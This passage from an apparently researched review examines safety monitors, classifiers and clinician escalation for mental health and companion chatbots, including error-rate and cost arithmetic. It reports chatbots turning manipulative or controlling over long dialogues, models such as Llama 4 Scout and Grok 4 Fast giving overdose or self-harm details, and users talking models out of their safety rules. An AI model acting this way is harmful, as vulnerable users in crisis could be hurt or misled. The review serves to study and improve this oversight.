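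SHIELD caught 59% of the bad replies when its instructions defined each concern, but 30% when they only named the concerns. Llama Guard 4, a ready-made classifier for general hazards, caught none. Each test conversation had only one message and one reply, so the study could not show whether SHIELD would detect attachment or isolation that developed gradually. Ben-Zion and colleagues also acknowledge that the people who defined the five concerns were mostly European men with backgrounds in psychiatry and neuroscience, and that society has not agreed on what boundaries an AI companion should keep.

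EmoGuard, the protective half of EmoAgent (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), changes what a character chatbot writes next. After every three turns, one module checks the conversation for distress, another looks for distorted thinking, and a third suggests where the conversation should go. A fourth combines their findings into advice that the character model is supposed to follow while staying in character.

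The researchers tested EmoGuard on simulated patients, not people. GPT-4o played patients who talked to popular characters on Character.AI and completed a standard depression questionnaire before and after each conversation. A rise of five points or more out of 27 counted as clinically meaningful. According to one of the paper's tables, scores rose by that much in 7 of 24 conversations (29.2%) with a domineering chief executive called Alex Volkov. Elsewhere the paper gives 9.4% for what seems to be the same condition. With EmoGuard, the rate fell to zero.

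This result shows that the advice changed the questionnaire answers of a language model simulating a depressed patient. There is reason to doubt that people would respond the same way. In the same simulations, more than 90% of conversations with patients who had delusions ended with a worse delusion score after only ten rounds. The researchers also used feedback from simulated patients to improve EmoGuard, then evaluated it with the same simulation.

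Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, combine a classifier with a supervising model, in three steps. A small classifier checks each user message together with everything that came before it, for signs of self-harm or harm to others. If it flags the message, a reasoning model checks whether the words are only metaphor or exaggeration, or describe past events with no sign of current danger. If the risk still seems real, the system gives the chatbot a clinical protocol for its next reply, which covers questions to ask, crisis services to mention and how to follow up. (Some services hand the conversation to a different model instead.)

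The researchers, most of whom work for the digital health company Sword Health, tested this system on simulated conversations based on real Reddit posts and labelled by five psychologists. It flagged 92% of the conversations with a real risk and 15% of the safe ones. With the system, the estimated chance that GPT-5-chat would respond to a risk in the way the psychologists considered proper rose from 63% to 89%, and for the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B from 28% to 88%.

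When the researchers scored individual messages instead of whole conversations, sensitivity fell from 92% to 57%. A person in danger usually writes more than one worrying message, so a system that misses the first may still catch a later one. In about a fifth of the risky conversations, the first flag came at least two turns after the point where the psychologists said the risk began. When more than one psychologist found a risk, their starting points differed by more than one turn a quarter of the time.

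### Rereading the dialogue after each turn

Chatbot misconduct also often begins after the first reply. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li et al., 2026) tested ten language models as companions in 1,300 invented situations, with a simulated user who tried to draw out a particular kind of bad behaviour. On average, 9.8% of one-turn dialogues contained the behaviour, compared with 28.1% of seven-turn dialogues. The increase does not show that individual replies got worse, because a longer dialogue gives a chatbot more chances to fail. But 84% of the seven-turn dialogues that went wrong did so after the first reply, so a test of first replies alone would miss most of the failures. The models also differed greatly, with a seven-turn rate of 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 57.9% for Qwen3-32B.

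Liao and colleagues used these failures to train a guardrail, CompanionGuard. It checks the latest reply in the context of the dialogue and labels it safe or assigns it to one of 13 categories, which include manipulation, control and infidelity. Its average F1 score across categories was 0.68, compared with 0.37 for a general-purpose safety model given the same policy. CompanionGuard was trained on the same kind of simulated dialogue, so it may perform worse with real users.

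*AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships* (Rath, Armstrong and Gorman, 2025) describes a "chaperone" that looks for signs of a parasocial relationship, meaning a one-sided attachment to a persona. The chaperone is a general language model, Claude Opus 4.1. After every message from the user or the chatbot, it rereads the entire dialogue and answers five separate times whether such a relationship is present. If all five answers are yes, the system stops the conversation or has the chatbot rephrase its reply.

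Claude wrote the 30 test dialogues, each 20 messages long. Ten depicted a parasocial relationship, ten a chatbot that flattered the user without such a relationship, and ten neither. When all five votes had to agree, the chaperone blocked all ten parasocial dialogues and none of the others. When a majority was enough, the chaperone also blocked six of the flattering dialogues. When a single vote was enough, it blocked nine of the flattering dialogues and three of the ordinary ones.

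Repeated checking gives a system more chances to catch a real danger, but also more chances to interrupt someone who is fine, as these last figures show. Under the single-vote rule, the chaperone wrongly flagged only 10 of the 200 messages in the ordinary dialogues, or 5%. But each dialogue contained 20 messages, any of which could trigger a block, and 30% of the dialogues were blocked. Rath and colleagues prefer unanimity because a missed sign can be caught a turn later, whereas a false alarm disrupts a harmless conversation immediately.

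The perfect score is weak evidence of how the chaperone would perform in real relationships. It blocked the parasocial dialogues after 2.2 messages on average, which suggests that the signs were obvious. It blocked one after the opening message, in which the user complained about the media and called the chatbot "the only source I trust now". That could be the start of an unhealthy attachment or just annoyance with newspapers. The chaperone would need to be tested on dialogues in which attachment forms gradually. Running it would also be expensive, since a dialogue of 20 messages requires up to 100 evaluations, each covering more text than the last.

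### Independent monitoring of transcripts

A monitoring tool can also stay out of the conversation and check the transcript. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) developed one for AI therapy, called ASTRA, which they describe in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*. They argue that a short exchange may not contain enough information to tell a risk from a figure of speech, and that the one important sentence can be hard to find in a long conversation. They also want the monitor to be separate from the chatbot, because users can persuade a model to ignore its own safety rules.

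ASTRA gives a complete transcript to GPT-5-Chat and asks for eight yes-or-no labels. Four concern the user: thoughts of self-harm, thoughts of harming others, flirting, and using the tool for an unintended purpose. The other four concern the AI therapist: a harmful or inadequate response to self-harm, the same for harm to others, flirting, and rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate remarks. Three clinicians wrote 100 test transcripts, with instructions to make about half of the risky behaviour subtle. Two other people labelled them, and a third settled disagreements.

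ASTRA identified every transcript in which the user expressed thoughts of self-harm, with no false alarms. It was less reliable at detecting misconduct by the AI, finding 74% of the bad responses to self-harm and 68% of the rude or inappropriate remarks. An inadequate response may contain no objectionable words because its fault is an omission, such as not asking whether the person is safe. ASTRA gave at least one wrong label to 22 of the 100 transcripts, but only nine had a mistake involving self-harm or harm to others.

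The sample was small, so even for user self-harm, the statistical range for sensitivity goes down to 84%. The people who set the correct answers used the same written definitions as the software, which probably helped the two agree. A companion service could not adopt the labels unchanged, because flirting breaches professional boundaries in therapy but may be what the user wants from a romance app.

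### How well current models recognise and answer a crisis

Most of these designs use a general language model to judge risk, so their performance depends on how well such models recognise it. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 600 Reddit posts. Mental health professionals labelled the posts for seven kinds of crisis, including self-harm, domestic violence, and active and passive suicidal thoughts, and recorded whether each crisis was ongoing or past. Active suicidal thoughts involve an intention, method or preparation, while passive ones involve a wish to be dead without a plan.

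Claude Sonnet 4 gave exactly the right set of labels for 82.2% of posts, GPT-5 for 81.8% and the small Llama 3.1 8B for 50.2%. A majority vote of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 84.5%. These scores may be slightly too high, because a psychologist rechecked the human labels only where they differed from those of GPT and Claude. Gemini's content filter also blocked 14 posts, which is a problem for a tool meant to find dangerous material.

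The errors often came from misreading context. One person described panic attacks about taking pills after a difficult change of medication, and said they had moved back in with their parents for fear of harming themselves. The clinicians found no crisis, but GPT-5 and Claude both labelled the post as past self-harm. Models also confused passive and active suicidal thoughts, which could lead to serious mistakes in a service that contacts a relative only when suicidal thoughts are active.

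A chatbot that recognises a crisis may still reply badly. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,044 messages from public mental health datasets, some of them synthetic, and collected three replies to each. A language model rated the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5. The table shows how often each model's replies scored 1.

| Model | All messages | Self-harm messages |
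|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | under 1.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The overall rates look low partly because 60% of the messages involved no crisis. The models did worst when people asked for information without explaining why they wanted it. When asked about fatal overdoses, Llama 4 Scout listed drugs and amounts. Grok 4 Fast often gave instructions after a brief caution. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues note that models gave answers like these even though they could label the same messages as crises.

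The ratings are approximate. GPT-4o mini, which sorted the messages into categories and rated the replies, was also one of the models under test, though it gave its own replies the lowest average score. Human experts who sorted a sample of the messages agreed only moderately, with a score of around 0.55 out of 1. The models also received each message without any earlier conversation, so the study does not show how they would behave in a long one.

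Newer models do better in longer exchanges, at least with simulated patients. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in various configurations on 200 cases involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or no risk, in conversations of up to 20 turns. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, at 99.0 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest score for handling risk, at 96.1. But a model can respond warmly and recommend help without learning how much danger the person is in. Across all configurations, the average score was 99.8 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring the risk, which means finding out what a clinician would need to know about it. The lowest score for exploring the risk was 22.1.

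GPT-4o played the patients and scored the conversations. Its scores matched the consensus of clinicians on 94.2% of items, so the scoring is probably sound. It is less certain that the simulated patients were realistic. Vowels and colleagues compared them with real users, but only in conversations without risk, because the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded people at risk. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the simulated crises resemble real ones.

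### Cases A and B in a classifier

In Case A, the user states that they will kill themselves on Friday and describes a plan. A classifier that checks single messages should flag this, because such tools detect explicit statements best. But the same person might only hint at the plan over an evening. They might mention that a neighbour will take the cat on Friday, then that they have repaid their brother, and later that they feel calm for the first time in months. None of these messages would justify a flag by itself. A system that rereads the dialogue has a better chance of detecting the risk because it can connect them. In *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a benchmark built from Chinese group chats, evidence of high risk often came late, was implicit or was scattered across messages, which suggests that this problem is common.

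Irony can cause a classifier to raise false alarms or miss real warnings. "Kill me now" after a dull meeting uses the language of a crisis, but the user is not in danger. "Don't worry, I won't be anyone's problem by the weekend" could be a house guest's sour joke about going home, or a warning. The right reading depends on what the user wrote earlier, and sometimes on things they never wrote down.

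In Case B, a single-message classifier would probably flag the line in which the user's character tells the ghost that on Friday at midnight they will be together for good. If the software also receives the opening of the chat, where the user described the haunted house and assigned the parts, there is good evidence that the line is fiction. The check that Areias and colleagues use to screen out metaphor and exaggeration might clear the line, though their description does not mention fiction. Verily's test does not show how many stories its filter would flag by mistake, because its safe messages were about health care.

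The same context can also hide a real danger. A person who intends to die on Friday could set up the same haunted house and write the same line. If the two transcripts were identical, no classifier could tell them apart, even with the full dialogue. The chatbot or a person would have to ask the user, and K-Bench suggests that language models are least reliable at exploring risk in this way.

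## Human review by clinicians: from an alert to a phone call

Some services have a clinician phone the user and ask directly about suicidal thoughts. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) give the most detailed account of this process in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*. They tested it with Sona, a voice and text mental health chatbot, on two groups of US adults: 624 who joined in April 2026 and 650 who joined in July. Participants had to have a job or health insurance, and the July group also had to have at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety.

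### The steps from alert to welfare check

In both phases, an alert could come from the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. Its ninth question asks how often in the past two weeks the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Any answer other than "not at all" triggered an alert. The chatbot did not write or score the questions.

In the second phase, a conversation could also trigger an alert. After each conversation ended, a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, read the whole transcript. It was instructed to raise an alert if it found evidence of suicidal thoughts, current or imminent self-harm, or imminent harm to others. The model also received notes on earlier conversations, but these alone could not trigger an alert.

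This model read only finished conversations, so Sona itself had to respond while the person was still talking. Its instructions were to ask a direct safety question when several indirect signs appeared together, such as hopelessness, giving away possessions or sudden calm after depression. These signs resemble the scattered hints in the harder version of Case A.

When the questionnaire triggered an alert, the user saw a message that gave details of 988, the US crisis line, and said a member of the team would contact them. At the same time, a notice appeared in the clinical team's channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The first clinician to take the case marked the notice with an "eyes" emoji to show colleagues that someone was dealing with it, then telephoned the user. The system kept prompting the clinician until they recorded what happened.

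On the phone, the clinician went through the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ). The first four cover recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. If the person answers yes to any of them, the clinician asks a fifth question, whether they are having thoughts of killing themselves right now. A yes to that question counts as "acute positive", even if the person has no plan.

After any positive result, the clinician was supposed to briefly assess the danger and, where needed, draw up a safety plan with the person. A safety plan typically lists someone's warning signs, ways of coping and people to call. The clinician could also refer the person to local services.

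If the result was acute positive, the clinician tried to keep the person on the line while a colleague called the emergency contact the person had named at enrollment. The team could also arrange transport to an emergency department. If they could not confirm that the person was safe, they could ask local services to visit the person for a welfare check. People who did not answer the first call received an email with crisis resources and up to three more calls over the next three days. In the second phase, clinicians could also send text messages.

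### What happened after 365 alerts

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People who triggered an alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26%) |
| Alerts | 81 | 284 |
| Average time to first contact attempt | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| People who completed the ASQ | 22 | 53 |
| Acute positive results | 0 | 1 |

Glasner and colleagues found no alerts that failed to reach the team, and clinicians recorded an outcome for all 365. They usually first tried to contact the user within a few minutes.

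The average for the second phase is less reliable because it covers only 91 of the 284 alerts. Clinicians were on duty around the clock from Monday to Friday, but 11 alerts arrived at the weekend, including 8 of the 50 that came from conversations. The longest delay reported in the paper is 58 minutes, so the average must exclude the weekend alerts unless staff answered them outside their hours. Unlike questionnaires, which a company can schedule for when its clinicians are at work, conversations can reveal suicidal thoughts at any time.

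Most people who triggered an alert never spoke or wrote to a clinician. The share of people reached rose from 31% in the first phase to 42% in the second. Text messages probably helped, since they accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts. But people in the second phase could trigger several alerts over a month, which gave the team more chances to reach them. The success rate per alert rose only from 31% to 35%.

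Most of the people whom clinicians failed to reach returned to the app. In the first phase, 48 of the 56 had at least one more conversation with Sona, and 17 were still using it a month later. In the second phase, 55 of 99 came back. Some may ignore calls from unknown numbers. Others may have been willing to talk to software about how they felt but not to a person.

Many of those who did talk to a clinician gave answers that did not match the alert. In the first phase, 15 of the 22 people who completed the ASQ answered no to all four opening questions, although they had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on the questionnaire. In the second phase, 30 of 71 assessments were negative. The questionnaire item is broad and covers passive thoughts of death, so some of these alerts were probably false positives. Some people may also have denied thoughts they really had because they were speaking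 to a stranger on the phone.

One of the 75 people assessed across both phases had an acute positive result. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 7%. This person had triggered an alert at the start of the study but did not respond to calls, emails or texts. A month later they triggered another and again did not pick up the phone, but they answered a text. They said they were having suicidal thoughts and described concrete plans, then declined to make a safety plan.

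The clinician could not reach the person's emergency contact and asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. The service worked with local police, who visited. The person said they did not intend to kill themselves, received information about local services and stayed at home. It is unclear whether the danger had passed or the person was unwilling to admit it to the police. It is also unclear whether they were already in danger a month earlier, when nobody could reach them. This was the only one of the 365 alerts that led to contact with emergency services.

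### Why the missed-case rate is unknown

Glasner and colleagues tested the model that read Sona's transcripts on a separate set of dialogues from the CRADLE-Dialogue benchmark, labelled by four clinical experts. The model raised an alert for all 58 dialogues with active suicidal thoughts and raised none for 307 of the 309 safe ones. *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* (Byun, Lott and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark because models that do well on single posts often lose track of risk as a conversation develops.

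The test was easier than real use in one respect, because its scores left out the ambiguous dialogues, which are the hardest to judge. The safe group contained only dialogues with no current crisis and no lesser warning sign, and the dangerous group contained only dialogues with active suicidal thoughts.

Long conversations may also lower models' performance. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, inserted 400 statements, some of them suicidal, at different points in therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations. They asked 49 language models and eight clinicians to identify the suicidal ones. The models' F1 scores fell as the statements came later, whereas the clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. Eight of the nine proprietary models still outperformed the clinicians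 at 200 turns, and repeating the instructions restored most of the models' lost performance on therapy transcripts.

To look for missed cases among Sona's own users, clinicians read the conversations of people who had reported suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire or triggered a conversation alert. They found no further active case that needed an alert. But they did not read the conversations of users who had done neither, which would include anyone who answered "not at all" on the questionnaire and then hinted at a plan too faintly for the model to detect. The study therefore could not estimate how many disclosures the system missed.

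A developer can estimate this by having clinicians read a random sample of conversations, including ones that nothing flagged. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, did so for Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where several of them work. Clinicians who did not know what the software had decided read 600 conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The paper calculates that Ash probably fails to give crisis resources to someone at risk in fewer than 0.5% of all conversations, but most conversations contain no such risk. Six cases are too few to show how often Ash responds when there is a risk, and the statistical range for that share is 54% to 100%.

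In a larger audit of 20,000 Ash conversations, a language model picked out possible cases for clinicians to check. The clinicians confirmed 80 cases that Ash's separate safety classifier had missed. In 77 of these, the chatbot had offered crisis resources anyway. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier group of 299 Ash users. Clinicians found no missed crises in 1,200 random sessions, but the study had excluded people with active suicidal thoughts.

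### Reassured, surprised and perhaps silent

Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven people from the second phase about being contacted by a clinician. Several found it reassuring. One had not expected to act on their thoughts but said "people were concerned about me, and that made me feel good". Another respected the app more after learning that someone was paying attention to what they told it.

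People were also surprised, including some who remembered reading that a clinician might call. One had assumed Sona would only give out a phone number. Another was uneasy about giving emergency contacts to "a person who called me out of the blue". Interviewees suggested putting the notice on a separate page at sign-up, outside the terms of service, and giving an estimate of how soon the call would come. If people read the notice but do not believe it, it is a weak basis for saying they agreed to the call.

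The seven interviewees had all heard from a clinician and agreed to a paid interview, so they cannot represent everyone who triggered an alert. The study has no interviews with people who chose not to answer the call, and those people are the most likely to have objected to it.

Glasner and colleagues worry that the possibility of a call affected what participants disclosed. Before the questionnaire, the app told them that reporting safety concerns could lead to contact from the clinical team. Some may therefore have hidden suicidal thoughts, and some who triggered an alert may have deliberately avoided the clinician. One respondent to the Elon University survey hid suicidal thoughts from a therapist for a similar reason.

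If many people hid their thoughts, the study would underestimate how common such thoughts are among Sona's users, and the system would miss some of the people it was built for. Because every participant received the notice, the study cannot show how many did. Researchers could measure this in a trial that randomly varies what people are told would happen after a disclosure. The question is more pressing because the interviewees asked for a clearer warning, and people who believe a warning have more reason to keep quiet.

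The paper suggests reserving direct contact for more serious disclosures. The app could ask the ASQ questions itself, and a clinician would call immediately only if the person reported current suicidal thoughts. Others would receive safety planning resources, and the team could coordinate with any therapist they already had. This would reduce unwanted calls, but someone who wanted to avoid a call would quickly learn which answer to give. Glasner and colleagues say a chatbot version of the ASQ would need testing first.

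### How other trials supervised their chatbots

Sona's arrangement is unusual. Of the 21 mental health chatbots that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, only seven had any human oversight while people used them, and in one of those the research team only kept in touch with participants. Trained counsellors monitored VCounselor's replies in real time. Clinicians monitored Limbic Care's conversations for harmful replies when it was used as part of group therapy in Britain's National Health Service. Only two of the 21 studies described a formal process for recording adverse events, and none defined what would count as one. Studies that reported no serious harm may therefore not have looked for it systematically.

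"Human oversight" can also refer to work done before anyone uses the chatbot. *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 reports on chatbots that support people with cancer. Fifteen mentioned human or expert oversight, but this included experts who helped write or check the content. Only eight described what would happen in a crisis.

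The Therabot trial had the most intensive supervision in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review, but staff checked each reply only after Therabot had sent it, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Participants could therefore read bad advice before staff contacted them to correct it. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct a reply, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. Participants sent roughly 26,000 messages, so staff intervened about once every 900 messages.

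Such a low rate makes the work hard to do well. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, cite research showing that even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. As a chatbot improves, its supervisors have fewer mistakes to correct and may become more likely to miss a serious one. Scult and colleagues conclude that reading everything could make a large service less safe, though they do not test this against Therabot's approach. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, whose chatbot uses the alternative they recommend.

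Grow Therapy's chatbot coaches people between sessions with a human therapist and has had more than 350,000 conversations. A second language model checks each message. If it detects a serious danger, it pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources and notifies the person's own therapist, who decides when to restore access. Other clinicians read a selection of conversations, giving priority to safety events but including some that were not flagged. They found that the software was unnecessarily sending people with panic symptoms to crisis resources, and the company adjusted the thresholds.

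An alert to a person's own therapist reaches someone who already knows them, whereas Sona's users heard from a stranger. Many of Sona's users could have had their own provider alerted instead, because 72% of those reached in the first phase and 60% in the second said they were already receiving mental health care. Glasner and colleagues think that involving this provider may often be better than calling emergency services, but it may be slower if the therapist is with another patient or asleep. Scult and colleagues do not report how many alerts therapists received or how quickly they responded.

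A clinician can also read the conversation before deciding whether to call. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week pilot by the mental health company Spring Health, in which software flagged 10 of 125 users. A clinician read each flagged transcript within two hours and decided that none of the ten users needed a call. The five flags for self-harm came from remarks that involved no suicidal thoughts, such as worries about death during a panic attack.

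This extra step might spare the writer in Case B the call that an alert would lead to under Sona's protocol. But two hours might be too long for the user in Case A. The pilot excluded anyone with recent suicidal thoughts, so it offers little evidence on whether clinicians can safely tell the two cases apart by reading.

In some trials, human oversight was too slow to help in an emergency or was never needed. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (2026), a study from the Charité hospital in Berlin, two researchers read transcripts twice a week. This may reveal a pattern of bad replies, but days could pass before anyone noticed that a user was in danger. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (2026), therapists could monitor a chatbot used alongside group therapy and receive alerts about harmful replies, but there were no alerts.

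### Do the calls help?

The Sona study shows that a company can connect a chatbot to a clinical team and have someone try to reach most flagged users within minutes, at least on weekdays. The study recruited about 1,300 people through Prolific and CloudResearch, which supply participants for online studies. These recruits may differ from people who look for a chatbot because they are in distress. The sample also left out people with neither a job nor health insurance. A service with millions of users would need far more staff.

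The study was not designed to show whether the calls reduced suffering or prevented deaths. Everyone was under the same protocol, so there was no comparison group. Of the people who reported suicidal thoughts at the start and completed the questionnaire again after 30 days, about half no longer reported any. But clinicians had never reached many of them, and people who enter a study at a bad time often improve without help. More than a third did not complete the second questionnaire. Suicide is also too rare for an effect on deaths to show up among 1,300 people in one month.

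The Therabot trial compared people given the chatbot with people on a waiting list. Over four weeks, depression scores fell by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale in the chatbot group and by 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. This is evidence that the chatbot and staff supervision together helped, but everyone who used Therabot was supervised, so the trial cannot show what the supervision contributed. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said that no such system was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

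Glasner and colleagues argue that reaching some people is better than offering no human contact, which is the norm for most chatbots. This is plausible for a user who welcomes the call. Whether it holds for users as a group depends partly on how many others stop confiding because they fear a call, and the study could not measure that.

The authors also have an interest in the answer. Suzette Glasner, the first author, is chief scientific officer of Pelago, the company that developed Sona. In *Building safety into mental health AI*, a page addressed to employers, she cites the first phase's 13% rate of suicidal thoughts and 11-minute average response time, but does not mention that clinicians failed to reach 69% of the people they tried to contact.

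## Error rates, workload and the threshold for stepping in

In the benchmark test by Glasner and colleagues, a language model read Sona's finished conversations. It missed no active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged only 2 of 309 safe conversations. If a chatbot with a million ordinary users ran the same model, about four in five flags could still be wrong.

### The share of flags that are right

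The positive predictive value (PPV), or the share of flags that are right, depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of all users who are in danger. Suppose a service has *N* users, and write *p* for prevalence, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity. Then *pN* users are in danger, and the software flags *Se* × *pN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* users are safe, but the software wrongly flags a share 1 − *Sp* of them. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives:

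*PPV* = (*p* × *Se*) / (*p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*))

The share of flags that are correct, or positive predictive value (PPV), depends on prevalence but not on the size of the service. In the random sample of 600 Ash conversations, six (1%) were real cases. The language model that Stamatis and colleagues used to search for cases flagged 11 conversations, including all six, so its PPV was 55%. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 0.15%, its PPV would be 15%.

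### A million users

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It warned that the estimate might change materially as its methods improved, but *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) still relied on OpenAI's 2025 figures.

Suppose 0.15% of a million users, or 1,500 people, are at acute risk in a given week, and the software checks each user once. With a sensitivity of 100%, it flags all 1,500. It also wrongly flags 2 in every 309 of the other 998,500, or about 6,460 people, so about 19% of its flags are correct.

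If each flag takes ten minutes to review, the week's flags take about 1,330 hours, which would occupy 33 people for a 40-hour week with no time for breaks, training or phone calls. OpenAI's percentage amounted to more than 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week, so on the same assumptions ChatGPT would need over 26,000 reviewers.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Correct flags | False flags | PPV | Reviewers |
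|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,500 | 6,460 | 19% | 33 |
| Specificity of 97.7% | 1,500 | 22,970 | 6% | 102 |
| Specificity of 99.8% | 1,500 | 2,000 | 43% | 15 |
| Five conversations per user | 1,500 | 31,900 | 4% | 139 |
| 20,000 ambiguous users, half of them flagged | 1,500 | 16,330 | 8% | 74 |

The two specificities are the ends of the statistical range from the Sona test. That range is wide because two errors are too few for a precise estimate. The lower end of the range for sensitivity is 93.8%, and at that rate the software would miss 93 people a week.

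Glasner and colleagues measured errors per dialogue, but many people talk to a companion several times a week. The fourth row assumes that each of a user's five conversations has an independent chance of a false alarm, and that reviewers read each flagged user's case once. In practice, repeated false alarms would probably involve the same few people, so fewer people would be wrongly flagged.

The ambiguous users in the last row are invented, but the Sona test included similar cases and left them out of its scores. If it used all 600 dialogues in the benchmark by Byun and colleagues, it excluded 233 from both sensitivity and specificity. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found that chatbots' risk ratings matched clinical standards adequately at the extremes of risk but failed systematically at intermediate levels.

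Some of the assumptions may be too pessimistic. GPT-5 wrote the benchmark dialogues from Reddit posts that Byun and colleagues had collected from forums about subjects such as suicide, abuse and depression. A user who wants a pasta recipe should be easier to recognize as safe than someone who wrote a sad post that clinicians judged safe, so specificity across all of a general assistant's users might be higher than in the test.

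It is also unclear how many of the 1,500 are in imminent danger. OpenAI counted people whose conversations contained certain indicators, using detection methods that make mistakes. If one in ten of the 1,500 were in imminent danger, fewer than 2% of all flags would concern such a person.

### When is a flag enough to act on?

A PPV of 19% may be plenty for one response and far too low for another. Let *q* be the probability that the danger is real, *B* the benefit of acting if it is, and *C* the cost of acting if it is not. The expected benefit of acting is *qB* and the expected cost is (1 − *q*)*C*. Acting is worthwhile when *qB* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, which rearranges to:

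*q* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Here *B* means the improvement over not acting, allowing for the chance that the step fails or makes things worse for someone who really is in danger.

The values below are invented. One unit is the annoyance of getting a crisis message that the user did not need.

| Step | *B* | *C* | Probability needed, compared with doing nothing | Probability needed, compared with the previous step |
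|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle prompt with a crisis line | 50 | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Message to a relative | 100 | 50 | 33% | 49% |
| Police visit | 200 | 600 | 75% | 85% |

At 19%, only the prompt is worthwhile. The last column is more useful because a service that might message a relative could show a prompt instead. Messaging the relative does 50 units more good than the prompt if the danger is real and 49 units more harm if it is not, so it is justified only when the probability of danger is at least about 49%. Comparing each step with doing nothing makes intrusive steps look easier to justify than they are.

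The formula gives a reason to require stronger evidence for more intrusive steps, a principle that Nguyen and colleagues apply to emotional overreliance. The required probability rises whenever the harm of a mistaken step grows faster than the benefit of a correct one. This is usually, but not always, true of intrusive steps. If a phone call were slightly more annoying than a prompt but saved ten times as many people, it would need less evidence.

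The benefit *B* of a police visit to someone in danger is the value of a life multiplied by the increase in that person's chance of survival. That increase may be small, and nobody has measured it for chatbot users. The high value of a life therefore does not by itself show that *B* far exceeds every possible *C*, or that the police should visit everyone with a flag. In the starting case, that policy would also send the police to about 6,460 people a week who were not at acute risk.

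The objection is stronger for help that people can turn down. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues modelled two treatments for US patients whom software had flagged as high-risk. Safety planning with follow-up calls cost $96 a year and reduced suicide attempts by 17%. Cognitive behavioural therapy cost $1,088 and reduced them by 53%. Safety planning with calls was good value if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide, and therapy if at least 1.7% would. Therapy's threshold was higher, despite its larger effect, because it cost about eleven times as much.

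With thresholds this low, a tool can be useful even if nearly all its flags are wrong. The thresholds do not justify an unwanted visit or a message to a relative. Ross and colleagues counted medical costs and, in some analyses, patients' time and lost work, but not fear, embarrassment or loss of trust.

For Case C, the widowed adult who no longer returns friends' calls, the benefit of stepping in is smaller because nobody's life is in immediate danger. In Nguyen and colleagues' conversations, flagging any reliance behaviour would have identified observable harm at most one time in six. Suppose a reminder to take a break does three units of good to someone the chatbot is harming and causes anyone else one unit of annoyance. The reminder is then worthwhile only if the probability of harm is at least 25%, so such a flag alone would not justify even this mild step.

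### One flag, several levels of danger

The 19% is an average across all flagged users. Someone who has chosen a night and has the pills is much more likely to be in danger than someone who writes that they wish they weren't here. A service that chooses among several steps needs to distinguish between these users.

Krishnan and colleagues tested whether moderation tools can distinguish levels of suicide risk. A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels: a passing or third-party mention, passive thoughts or serious distress, active thoughts with signs such as research into methods, and a recent or imminent attempt. OpenAI's moderation tool separated the lower two levels from the upper two well, with an F1 score of 0.86. When it had to identify the exact level, its average F1 across the levels fell to 0.40, and it put too many posts in the most severe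 category.

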